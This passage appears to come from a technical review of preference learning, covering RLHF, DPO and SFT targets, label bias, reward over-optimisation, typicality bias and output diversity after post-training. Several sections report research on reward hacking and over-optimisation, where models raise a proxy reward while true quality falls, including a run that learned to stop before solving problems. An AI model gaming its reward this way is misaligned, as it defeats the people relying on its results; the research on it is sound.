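The Borda count does not reflect how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 20 units each. The average user gains 3.2 units, but four out of five labels favour the answer without the information, so the answer with it gets a fitted reward that is lower by ln 4. At β = 0.1, its odds against the other answer are about a million times lower in the target than in the reference model.

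Fitting ranks answers by average benefit if the differences between judges amount to noise with the same distribution for every answer. In general, no method can recover that ranking from comparisons, since different benefits can produce identical comparisons. Average benefit is also not always the better standard, because it gives full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

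They used Anthropic's comparisons to test the effect of pooling. In these comparisons, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The jailbreak rate in the table is how often the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a model. Helpfulness accuracy is how often it agreed with human choices on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
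|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model predicts a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when judges would disagree. The cautious version ranks answers by the bottom of that range (the first percentile), so an answer that is very helpful by one criterion and harmful by the other scores badly. This nearly halved the jailbreak rate compared with the standard model but lowered accuracy by two points. The experiment scored existing answers and did not train a language model on the new reward.

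### How sharpness magnifies a mistake

Random labeling errors mostly make the target less sharp. If judges press the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, C's recorded win rate against A falls from 80% to 74% and the fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05. The effect on the target is much the same as raising β by a third.

A bias towards one answer is more harmful because the RLHF target magnifies it exponentially. An error of ε in an answer's reward multiplies that answer's odds against every other answer by exp(ε/β). An error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1.

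The table shows the running example when all judges overrate B by 1, which puts B's reward above C's. The win rates are against the reference model, as scored by accurate judges.

| Target | Probability of B, accurate labels | Probability of B, biased labels | Win rate, accurate labels | Win rate, biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred samples | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
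| IPO, β = 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 0.0015 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The bias has little effect on SFT because SFT's tilt is mild. Label accuracy affects RLHF with a weak penalty the most. RLHF still has a higher win rate than SFT here, but only because B is a decent answer. If the judges overrated A by 2 instead, RLHF at β = 0.1 would give A 99.9% of the time and have a win rate of 0.39, compared with 0.48 for SFT.

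When there are very many possible answers, selecting for high reward also selects for errors that raise the reward. Suppose true quality and reward error vary independently across the reference model's answers, each following a bell curve, with standard deviations s and e. The exponential tilt raises average quality by s²/β and average error by e²/β. If e is half of s, a fifth of the apparent improvement is error, whatever the value of β. The KL divergence from the reference model is (s² + e²)/(2β²), so in this idealised case average true quality keeps rising with the square root of the divergence. It can fall if very large errors are more common than a bell curve implies, or if they occur mainly in poor answers.

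### Over-optimisation

In practice, quality often falls once training has pushed the fitted reward high enough, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised against those with reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score. It rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. In a post on the work, also titled *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, they add that a KL penalty limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

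Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov et al. (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that targets a fixed margin between winner and loser. With all three, quality declined at large KL divergences, often before training had completed one pass through the dataset. IPO's finite gap did not prevent this decline, and it does not correct a bias that many labels share. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), notes that over-optimisation recurs in RLHF, DPO and best-of-n, and concludes that it is a general consequence of optimising an imperfect stand-in for human judgement.

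How far a developer can safely go depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Given M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average reward can't rise by more than

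σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The term with K is the most that a model can gain by moving that far from the reference. The term with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the labels carry no information about the rest. In this simplified setting a good choice of comparisons comes close to the bound.

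They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers and either selected among them by best-of-n or reweighted them by the RLHF tilt. With the smallest reward model, the highest gold score reached grew almost exactly in line with √(log M), which explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M fit nearly as well, at 99.0%, and √(log M) was clearly better only for the larger reward models. The results were similar for best-of-n and the tilt. They also held when the labels were drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed a third of them, although the fit was slightly looser.

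Under this law, collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises the bound by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted KL divergence grow with log M. In the bell-curve calculation above, divergence is proportional to 1/β², so a developer with 500 times the data could lower β by only about 30%. These experiments used no human labels and reweighted stored answers instead of training a language model, so the law still needs to be tested under ordinary training.

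### A taste for familiar text

A shared bias does particular damage to variety if it favours answers that the reference model already gives often. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human judges have such a typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and tend to believe text that is easy to process. The researchers write the reward as

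r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the RLHF target gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1+α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

With the bias, lowering β widens the differences between the probabilities of equally good answers, which would otherwise keep their reference proportions at every β. Suppose A, B and C are equally good and have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.01, judges prefer A to C only 51% of the time, but the exponent is 6, so the target probabilities are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.004. The target is the same whenever α is five times β. SFT on preferred samples would move the probabilities only to 0.504, 0.299 and 0.197.

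Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model that predicted the more helpful answer from the difference in log-likelihood under a reference model. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the reference model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A difference of one standard deviation in likelihood multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.42 with Llama and 1.47 with GLM. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49. They also tested five smaller base models on four preference datasets, and the preferred answer was the more likely one in 52% to 62% of pairs.

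These values of α can't go directly into the formula for the target, because the researchers measured the average log-likelihood per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of L tokens, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(βL). With α = 0.57 and L = 100, that is 1.06 at β = 0.1, 1.6 at β = 0.01 and 6.7 at β = 0.001. The evidence supports a real bias, but unless the penalty is very weak, the sharpening it implies for long answers is much milder than the unadjusted α would suggest.

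Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. Typical text may be clearer or better organised, and a rater who rewards that is not making a mistake, so the estimate of α includes some legitimate preference. GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets in the broader check, so human psychology alone does not explain the pattern.

### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a collapsed model still gives the most typical response to each prompt, but that the most typical response to a request for several jokes is a varied set.

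The experiments in *Verbalized Sampling* covered poems, stories and jokes, with 30 outputs for each prompt. The diversity score is 100 when outputs are unrelated in meaning and 0 when they are identical. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Score: one at a time | Score: list | Score: list with probabilities | People: one at a time | People: list | People: list with probabilities |
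|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The full method raised the diversity score by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and larger models gained more. Most of the gain on the automatic score came from asking for a list, and the stated probabilities added less. Some smaller models wrote worse text when they had to produce several candidates at once.

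Later comparisons cast doubt on the need to ask models for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all possible answers. When models gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, also asking for probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% but raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 92.4% to 93.8%.

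Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. In 200 separate calls, it chose A every time. They measured error by total variation distance, which runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). Over five tasks, the error averaged 0.52 for separate calls and 0.03 when the model described the distribution in a single call. A list of examples worked as well as explicit probabilities.

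Jang and colleagues also present evidence that typicality bias in preference labels does not fully explain collapse. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, whose developers describe supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, had an average error of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model. OLMo-2's developers released every training stage, and its error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. About 40% of that increase came before any preference training. Biased labels may have contributed to the rise during DPO, but a sharp target with unbiased labels could also explain it. These errors come from choices between A and B, a task very different from the creative writing that the typicality account mainly addresses.

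### Sharpening without a reward

When all answers are equally good, the target under typicality bias is the reference distribution raised to a power. Some researchers have suggested that much of what reinforcement learning achieves in mathematics is this kind of sharpening, which makes a model give answers it already favoured more consistently. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* by training the same models with the same algorithm and changing only the reward. One version rewarded correct solutions, and the other rewarded an answer's log-probability under the starting model. Neither had a KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved on two mathematics benchmarks, at its best checkpoint and at the end of training.

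| Reward | Math-500, best | Math-500, end | Minerva, best | Minerva, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 66.8 | 66.9 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| Log-probability | 63.5 | 19.6 | 25.2 | 10.4 |
| Log-probability, fixed length | 63.1 | 60.0 | 26.1 | 24.6 |

Sharpening improved the model at first and then ruined it, although its reward kept rising. The optimiser worked correctly, but the target was flawed. It favoured the most probable answers, which are very short, so the model learned to stop before solving the problem. When Mittal and colleagues removed the advantage of stopping early by scoring a fixed number of tokens, most of the collapse disappeared.

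On harder problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, the reward for correct solutions had a clearer lead, including when the model could make several attempts. Combining it with mild sharpening (an exponent of 1.25) occasionally improved the results slightly. Strong sharpening, or a weak influence of the reward, made training unstable.

Preference training would produce the same collapse towards short answers only if judges favoured answers with a high probability as a whole. The typicality bias measured in HelpSteer is a preference for a high average probability per token, which gives short answers no automatic advantage.

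## Whether training reaches the target

The target formulas describe the distribution that minimizes a loss, but a training run may not reach it. Measuring the shortfall requires the judges' exact preference probabilities, which human judges can't supply. Zhang and Ranganath obtained them by using a language model as the judge.

### RLHF, DPO and SFT under the same judge

The researchers used two datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. For each, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on all the answers, both preferred and rejected, to get a starting model. They trained another copy of Pythia as a judge to pick the better of two answers, and it matched the dataset's labels 68.8% of the time. They averaged its predictions over both orders of the answers and multiplied the log-odds by five, which turned a 60% preference into an 88% one. They then used the judge to relabel every comparison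 and to score the trained models on 100 test prompts per dataset. This let them calculate each target's win rate and compare it with the trained model's.

On OpenAssistant, SFT on preferred samples matched the variance formula's prediction. DPO matched its prediction under a strong penalty but fell short under a weak one. RLHF fell well short of its prediction. The table gives RLHF's percentage win rates against the starting model, with rewards from a fitted reward model and from the judge itself.

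| Dataset | Source of reward | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fitted reward model | 70 | 64 | 69 | 55 |
| Anthropic | Judge | 42 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| OpenAssistant | Fitted reward model | 62 | 64 | 67 | 58 |
| OpenAssistant | Judge | 50 | 44 | 54 | 46 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the target's win rate rises as β falls, so each row should decrease from left to right, but none does. Errors in the reward model can't be the main cause, because using the judge's exact preferences instead lowered the win rate in all eight comparisons.

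Some runs left the model worse than it started. When the score is the average win probability, as in IPO, and the judge supplies it exactly, the target wins at least 50% of the time against the starting model. On Anthropic's data at β = 1, the trained model won only 45% of the time, so on the test prompts the starting model would have scored higher on the objective.

Another comparison changed only the noise in the gradient estimates. Subtracting the reward of a random reference answer from each reward makes these estimates noisier but leaves the target unchanged. On Anthropic's data at β = 0.001, RLHF won 70% of the time without the subtraction and 52% with it. On OpenAssistant at β = 0.1, however, it won 67% of the time without the subtraction and 73% with it.

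Zhang and Ranganath then tested what predicted the win rate across 72 combinations of dataset, score, β and source of preferences. A lower training loss went with a higher win rate (p < 0.0001). They found no significant effect of β (p = 0.13), of the source of preferences (p = 0.97) or of the choice between logit, logarithm and identity (p between 0.54 and 0.87). The test for β measures a steady trend, so it could miss an effect if a middle value were best. The correlation with training loss is rough evidence, because losses with different scores and β are not on a common scale.

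These results limit how well a developer can predict a trained model from its target. At β = 0.1, the RLHF target is much sharper than the SFT target and has a higher win rate, but the model from a particular RLHF run may have neither property. Zhang and Ranganath note that methods with better targets are harder to optimise, from SFT, the easiest, to RLHF, the hardest. They recommend running reinforcement learning with several random seeds. Their experiment used one small model and did not measure variety. It also tuned the learning rate on only one dataset, so better-tuned training might come closer to the targets.

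### When the model can't represent the target

Even perfect optimisation cannot reach the target distribution if no setting of the network's parameters reproduces it. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse how RLHF and DPO differ in that case. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and score each method by the RLHF objective with the true reward.

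| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model can express the target** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Language model can't** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

The three-answer example shows how a limited language model hurts DPO. Let β be 1 and C's reward be 10, so that C wins almost every comparison. Suppose also that the network can't treat A and C differently and must multiply their reference probabilities by the same factor. RLHF's objective depends on the size of C's reward, so RLHF raises A and C together at B's expense and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.68, 0.05 and 0.27. DPO fits the win frequencies instead. B usually beats A and nearly always loses to C, and these results almost cancel because A appears in more of the comparisons. DPO's optimum is 0.51, 0.28 and 0.21, so it gives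 C, the best answer, less often than RLHF does.

If the reward model had this blind spot and the language model did not, RLHF would inherit the error, but DPO could still reach the full target. When both models are limited, RLHF and DPO perform equally well if the two models can express exactly the same rewards. In that case, online DPO, which draws new pairs during training, can outperform both methods, but it can't close the gap when only the language model is limited.

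A language model has the more difficult function to learn. A reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a language model must choose each token according to what may follow. If q is the value of a token under the target, then for every token except the last,

q(token) = β log E[exp(q(next token)/β)],

where the average runs over next tokens drawn from the reference model. For the last token, q is the reward. The values therefore mix the reward with the habits of the reference model, even when the reward itself is simple. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is why developers can often manage with a small reward model but need a larger language model.

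The same difference affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers and a reward in which only k of the d features of the first token matter. With n comparisons, a reward model can reach an error of about k log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least about d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's bound is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants. Reaching the lower error requires a search for the best small set of features, which is slow. The faster estimator they analyse has a guaranteed error of about √(k log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least on the order of d², and for n that large the faster estimator's guarantee is weaker than d/n, so the proof doesn't establish that it has an advantage over DPO.

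Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, and another model of the same size provided the true rewards. They weakened the language model by freezing half of its layers and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the language model was weak, and online DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether or not the language model was too. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model also learned the preferences better than DPO did, and its advantage was larger with less data.

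These findings don't explain the Pythia results. The theory implies that exact preferences should help RLHF, but using them lowered the win rate in Zhang and Ranganath's runs. The theory assumes that training finds the optimum, and that assumption didn't hold in those runs.

### Too little data for SFT

SFT came closest to its target in the Pythia experiment, but it too can miss when data are scarce. Skobelev and colleagues examine what this does to variety. Imagine repeating the fine-tuning many times with fresh data. Let p be the distribution that supplies the data, q the fitted model and b the average of q minus p. Writing C for collision probability, the expected gap is

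E[C(q)] − C(p) = variance of q + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y) b(y),

where the variance is summed over all answers. The variance and the squared bias are never negative, so they push the model towards narrow output. The last term, which the researchers call target–bias alignment, can have either sign. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers that are common in the target.

Training can leave a model narrower or more varied than its SFT target. Suppose a developer trains on best-of-4 answers from the running example, whose distribution is 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59 and whose collision probability is 0.47. A model that copies the exact frequencies of ten such answers is unbiased, but those frequencies have a variance of 0.05 across samples. This raises the expected collision probability to 0.53, so the model is too narrow. A model that has not yet moved from the reference distribution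 has a squared bias of 0.35 and an alignment term of −0.44. Adding these to 0.47 gives a collision probability of 0.38, so the model is too varied.

To measure the three terms, Skobelev and colleagues trained small models on two artificial languages whose next-token probabilities they knew exactly. For each language, they trained 100 models at each of 100 dataset sizes. In one language, the models started from random parameters and were too varied. They stayed too varied with the smallest datasets, but with most larger ones they became too narrow before approaching the target. In the other language, the researchers first taught each model to favour 32 common tokens. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, the collision probability was about 4.5 times the target's. Differences between runs accounted for most of the excess, and the alignment term was negative. That term was positive only between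 about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences and never explained more than 31% of the gap. Whether a model starts out too varied or too narrow therefore does not reliably predict the direction of its error after training.

They then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on human data. For surveys, a prompt described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed answers. For programming, the models learned from accepted solutions in CodeNet, a collection of contest submissions. The similarity score for programming compared the structure of pairs of programs. The table shows median collision ratios. A ratio of 1 means the model's outputs are as varied as the human data, and a higher ratio means they are less varied. The survey columns refer to the General Social Survey, which covers US adults. The highest ratio is the maximum over the dataset sizes they tried.

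| Model | Survey: before | Survey: highest after training | Survey: all data | Code: before | Code: all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |

Qwen3.5-2B started with an effective number of answers at the human level, but training on a small survey sample cut that number by more than half. It recovered with more data, and across three surveys all four models stayed within 10% of the human level once they had trained on more than about 3,000 answers. Their answer distributions also moved closer to the human one, with the median total variation distance falling from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The effective number of answers stayed close to the human level when the researchers compared the models with respondents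 whose answers they had not used in training.

The code results are less certain. The similarity score covers only programs that Python can parse, which were just 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's output before training. The models also ran with different default settings, so comparisons between them are unreliable. The theorem that limits the collision gap to the square root of the forward KL divergence is of little use here, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token over a 300-token program gives a divergence of 3, which limits the gap to √3, but the gap can't exceed 1 anyway.

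Skobelev and colleagues split a diversity gap into the part caused by imperfect fitting, which more data can shrink, and the part caused by the objective. In the running example, the RLHF target at β = 0.1 has a collision probability of 0.997, compared with 0.43 for a distribution that matches the judges' proportions, and more data cannot remove that difference.

### Why reinforcement learning narrows output

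Researchers disagree about which of these parts causes a model to give only one answer after reinforcement learning. The table shows what three explanations predict when the KL penalty is weak.

| Explanation | Two equally good answers | One slightly better but rarer answer | Implied remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL settles on one mode of a varied target | The model keeps the one it finds first | The model keeps the one it finds first | Fit by forward KL |
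| The target is itself concentrated | The model keeps both, in their reference ratio | The model moves to the better one | Change the reward or strengthen the penalty |
| Learning dynamics favour frequent answers | The more common one gains steadily | The more common one may gain at first | Offset the effect of frequency |

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) defends the reverse KL explanation, arguing that GRPO implicitly minimises the reverse KL divergence to a reward-weighted distribution and therefore reinforces the first good solution it finds. The paper's own derivation weakens this argument. It starts from reward maximisation with an entropy bonus of weight α, for which the target distribution is proportional to exp(r/α). GRPO has no such bonus, so the paper takes α to zero, which puts all the target's probability on the highest-reward answer. A perfect forward KL fit to that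 target would be just as narrow as a reverse KL fit.

Their remedy, DMPO, changes both the target and how the model is fitted to it. For each group of sampled answers, it computes shares proportional to exp(r/α) and compares them with shares based on the model's average log-probability per token. It then adds the mean squared difference to the GRPO loss. DMPO worked best with α around 1. At that setting, an answer with the maximum reward of about 1.1 gets only about three times the share of an answer with zero reward, so this target is far flatter than GRPO's.

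Li and colleagues tested DMPO on hard optimisation problems presented as images, such as finding a short route through several cities. The score measures how close a model's solutions come to a conventional solver's. GRPO scored 38.4, the matching term alone 38.5 and the combination 43.1. In mathematics, DMPO raised average accuracy from 42.5% to 44.5%. The method is useful, but these scores measure solution quality, not how many different solutions a model finds. The DMPO model also had lower entropy than the GRPO model, the opposite of what one would expect if the benefit came from covering more modes.

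*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* puts the blame on learning dynamics. Suppose training adjusts one logit per answer by small steps up the gradient of the average reward, with no KL penalty. Each logit then rises at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. For two answers i and j,

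d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where a is the advantage. If two answers have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains on the other.

In the running example, let B and C be correct with a reward of 1 and let A be wrong with a reward of 0. The average reward starts at 0.5, so the logit of B initially rises at a rate of 0.15 and that of C at 0.10. The odds of B against C start at 1.5 to 1. Solving the equations gives odds of 2.2 to 1 when A's probability has fallen to 10%, 4.8 to 1 at 1%, and 13 to 1 at 0.1%. Without a penalty, all mixtures of B and C are equally good once A's probability is zero, so their final ratio depends on the path of training rather than on the target.

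This collapse is inevitable only under narrower conditions than the paper suggests. A KL penalty changes the objective so that the optimum has B and C at 1.5 to 1 however small β is, although a weak penalty may take very long to restore that ratio. When rewards differ, an early lead does not always last. Suppose B has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.9, while C has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1. The average reward is 0.91, so B's advantage is negative and C gains on it. If C had started with a probability of one in a million, it would gain too slowly to notice in an ordinary run.

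A small grid experiment in the paper is good evidence for the explanation based on training dynamics. Two destinations had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. Training with GRPO and an entropy bonus reached both destinations early on but ended with nearly 100% of samples at the first. An entropy bonus over whole paths has a target of 35 to 7, or 83% at the first, so the target is not concentrated enough to explain the result. In another grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region. So did FlowRL, which uses reverse KL to fit a target that rises with reward. That target covers all four regions equally, so FlowRL failed to reach it. This failure also fits the reverse KL explanation, because in both explanations the model learns mainly from the answers it already gives.

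The researchers' remedy divides each reward by the answer's frequency in the sampled group. They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers. The table shows what percentage of the valid answers the trained models found.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| GRPO with scaled rewards | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

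The improvement is large, but it doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because the scaling changes both the dynamics and the target. The result also depended on how well the group frequencies estimated the true frequencies. On causal graphs, the method found 17.6% of the valid answers with groups of 4, hardly more than GRPO. With groups of 16, it found between 33.1% and 43.9%, depending on the limit on the scaling.

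The strongest evidence that the target itself is concentrated comes from unequal rewards. In GX-Chen and colleagues' simulation, the model switched to a rarer but better output at about the predicted β. A model that simply kept the first good answer it found would not have switched. When rewards are equal, the evidence suggests that training dynamics, rather than the target, cause the concentration. In their two-number task, for example, most ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one of the numbers.

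A developer can check for this in a real training run by choosing prompts with several answers of equal reward and comparing the answers' relative frequencies before and after training. A KL-penalised target preserves those ratios, so if the common answers have become more frequent relative to the rare ones, the change comes from the training process rather than the target.

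## Measured diversity after training, and when narrow output helps or harms

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that RLHF narrows a model's output more than SFT does. The target formulas predict this when the KL penalty is weak and the SFT data are varied. Developers now usually apply several methods in sequence, so researchers have since measured diversity after each stage.

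*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures diversity across the training stages of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with public checkpoints. It scores how unpredictable each new answer is to a language model given the earlier answers as context. On two sets of prompts, diversity fell at every step from the base model to SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues found the same order when they asked OLMo-2 to choose between A and B. This decline could mean that each loss sharpens the model's distribution, or that the data at each stage are narrow.

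### Diversity at each stage of training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a later model in the same family, all with 7 billion parameters. Apart from the base model, the versions belong to three lines:

- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data were about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
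- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO.

After SFT, the Think and Instruct lines went through DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and no KL penalty. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and removed any written reasoning before measuring diversity. The table shows changes in semantic diversity (the average distance in meaning between two answers) as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

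| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

A second measure, the effective number of different meanings among the 16 answers, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. A third, which counts distinct word sequences, often rose. On story prompts, the final Think model varied its wording much more than the base model did (0.80, up from 0.23), but its stories were more alike in meaning (semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20). The fourth measure, which tests whether answers contradict one another, fell on most tasks, though less consistently.

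DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity in one line and 4% in the other. DPO has little diversity to remove when the starting model has already lost most of it. SFT caused the largest single loss because its data came from two similar teachers. In the three-answer example, where the SFT data came from the reference model, SFT tilted the distribution only mildly.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data largely determine where diversity disappears, but their design can't isolate the cause. The Instruct line's 38% drop in diversity combines the 62% drop it inherited from Think with a partial recovery. Broader data may have caused the recovery, but further training on any different text might have done the same. The number of teachers, the kind of answers and the presence of reasoning all changed together, and the DPO pairs differed too. No comparison changed only the loss function,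 so the study can't rank loss functions by how much they narrow a model.

The RL-Zero result is also weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because the training may have changed the model too little to reduce it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

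In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of data variety in SFT by keeping the loss and the amount of data the same. They trained models with 2.5 billion parameters on sets of about 200,000 short stories with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. The variety of topics in the output rose with the variety in the data.

They also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 at several sizes. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. In their own training runs, models that fitted the SFT data more closely were less varied, and adding examples reduced variety further. Skobelev and colleagues, however, found that their models recovered human levels of variety with enough survey data. The two results are compatible if more data moves a model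 closer to its target, because survey answers from thousands of people are much more varied than a typical instruction dataset.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' answers were alike because the models wrote out their reasoning. Suppressing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, but their own figures for summaries contradict this. Semantic diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 for summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 for summaries of news articles, against the base model's 0.28. The judged quality of the news summaries fell by 48%, so much of the extra variety may have come from bad summaries.

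### Removing wrong answers and narrowing the right ones

A model can become less varied just by making fewer mistakes. Suppose that in the three-answer example A is wrong and B and C are both right. The reference model has 2.6 effective answers overall and 1.9 among its correct answers. A trained model that never gives A but keeps B and C in their original ratio of 3 to 2 has 1.9 effective answers, and the whole drop comes from removing the wrong answer. If the trained model instead gives C 95% of the time and B 5%, it has 1.1 effective answers, and about 0.8 of the total drop of 1.5 comes from narrowing among correct answers.

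Karouzos and colleagues made the same comparison on six tasks with checkable answers, using semantic diversity.

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% |
| Three mathematics tasks | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the variety lost in training was among incorrect answers. The programming figures depend on a general measure of textual meaning, which may miss differences in how programs work. On IFEval, where many texts can satisfy the same instructions, most of the loss was among acceptable answers. In mathematics, correct answers varied little even before training. The base model had about 1.7 effective correct answers, and most of the trained models had between 1.3 and 1.6.

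Researchers often use pass@k as evidence that a model has kept its variety, although it does not distinguish one correct answer from another. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compares two training methods that started from the same checkpoint. Three measures of diversity moved in opposite directions for the two methods, by a large margin that held across random seeds, but pass@k did not reveal the difference.

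### When a sharp target is wanted

A sharp target suits a question with one correct answer, or a safety-critical reply that the user will see only once. In the running example, RLHF at β = 0.1 gives the worst answer, A, about twice in a million replies. Preference matching, which reproduces the judges' proportions, gives it about 143,000 times in a million. If A were a dangerous dose of a medicine, no amount of added variety would justify using the softer target.

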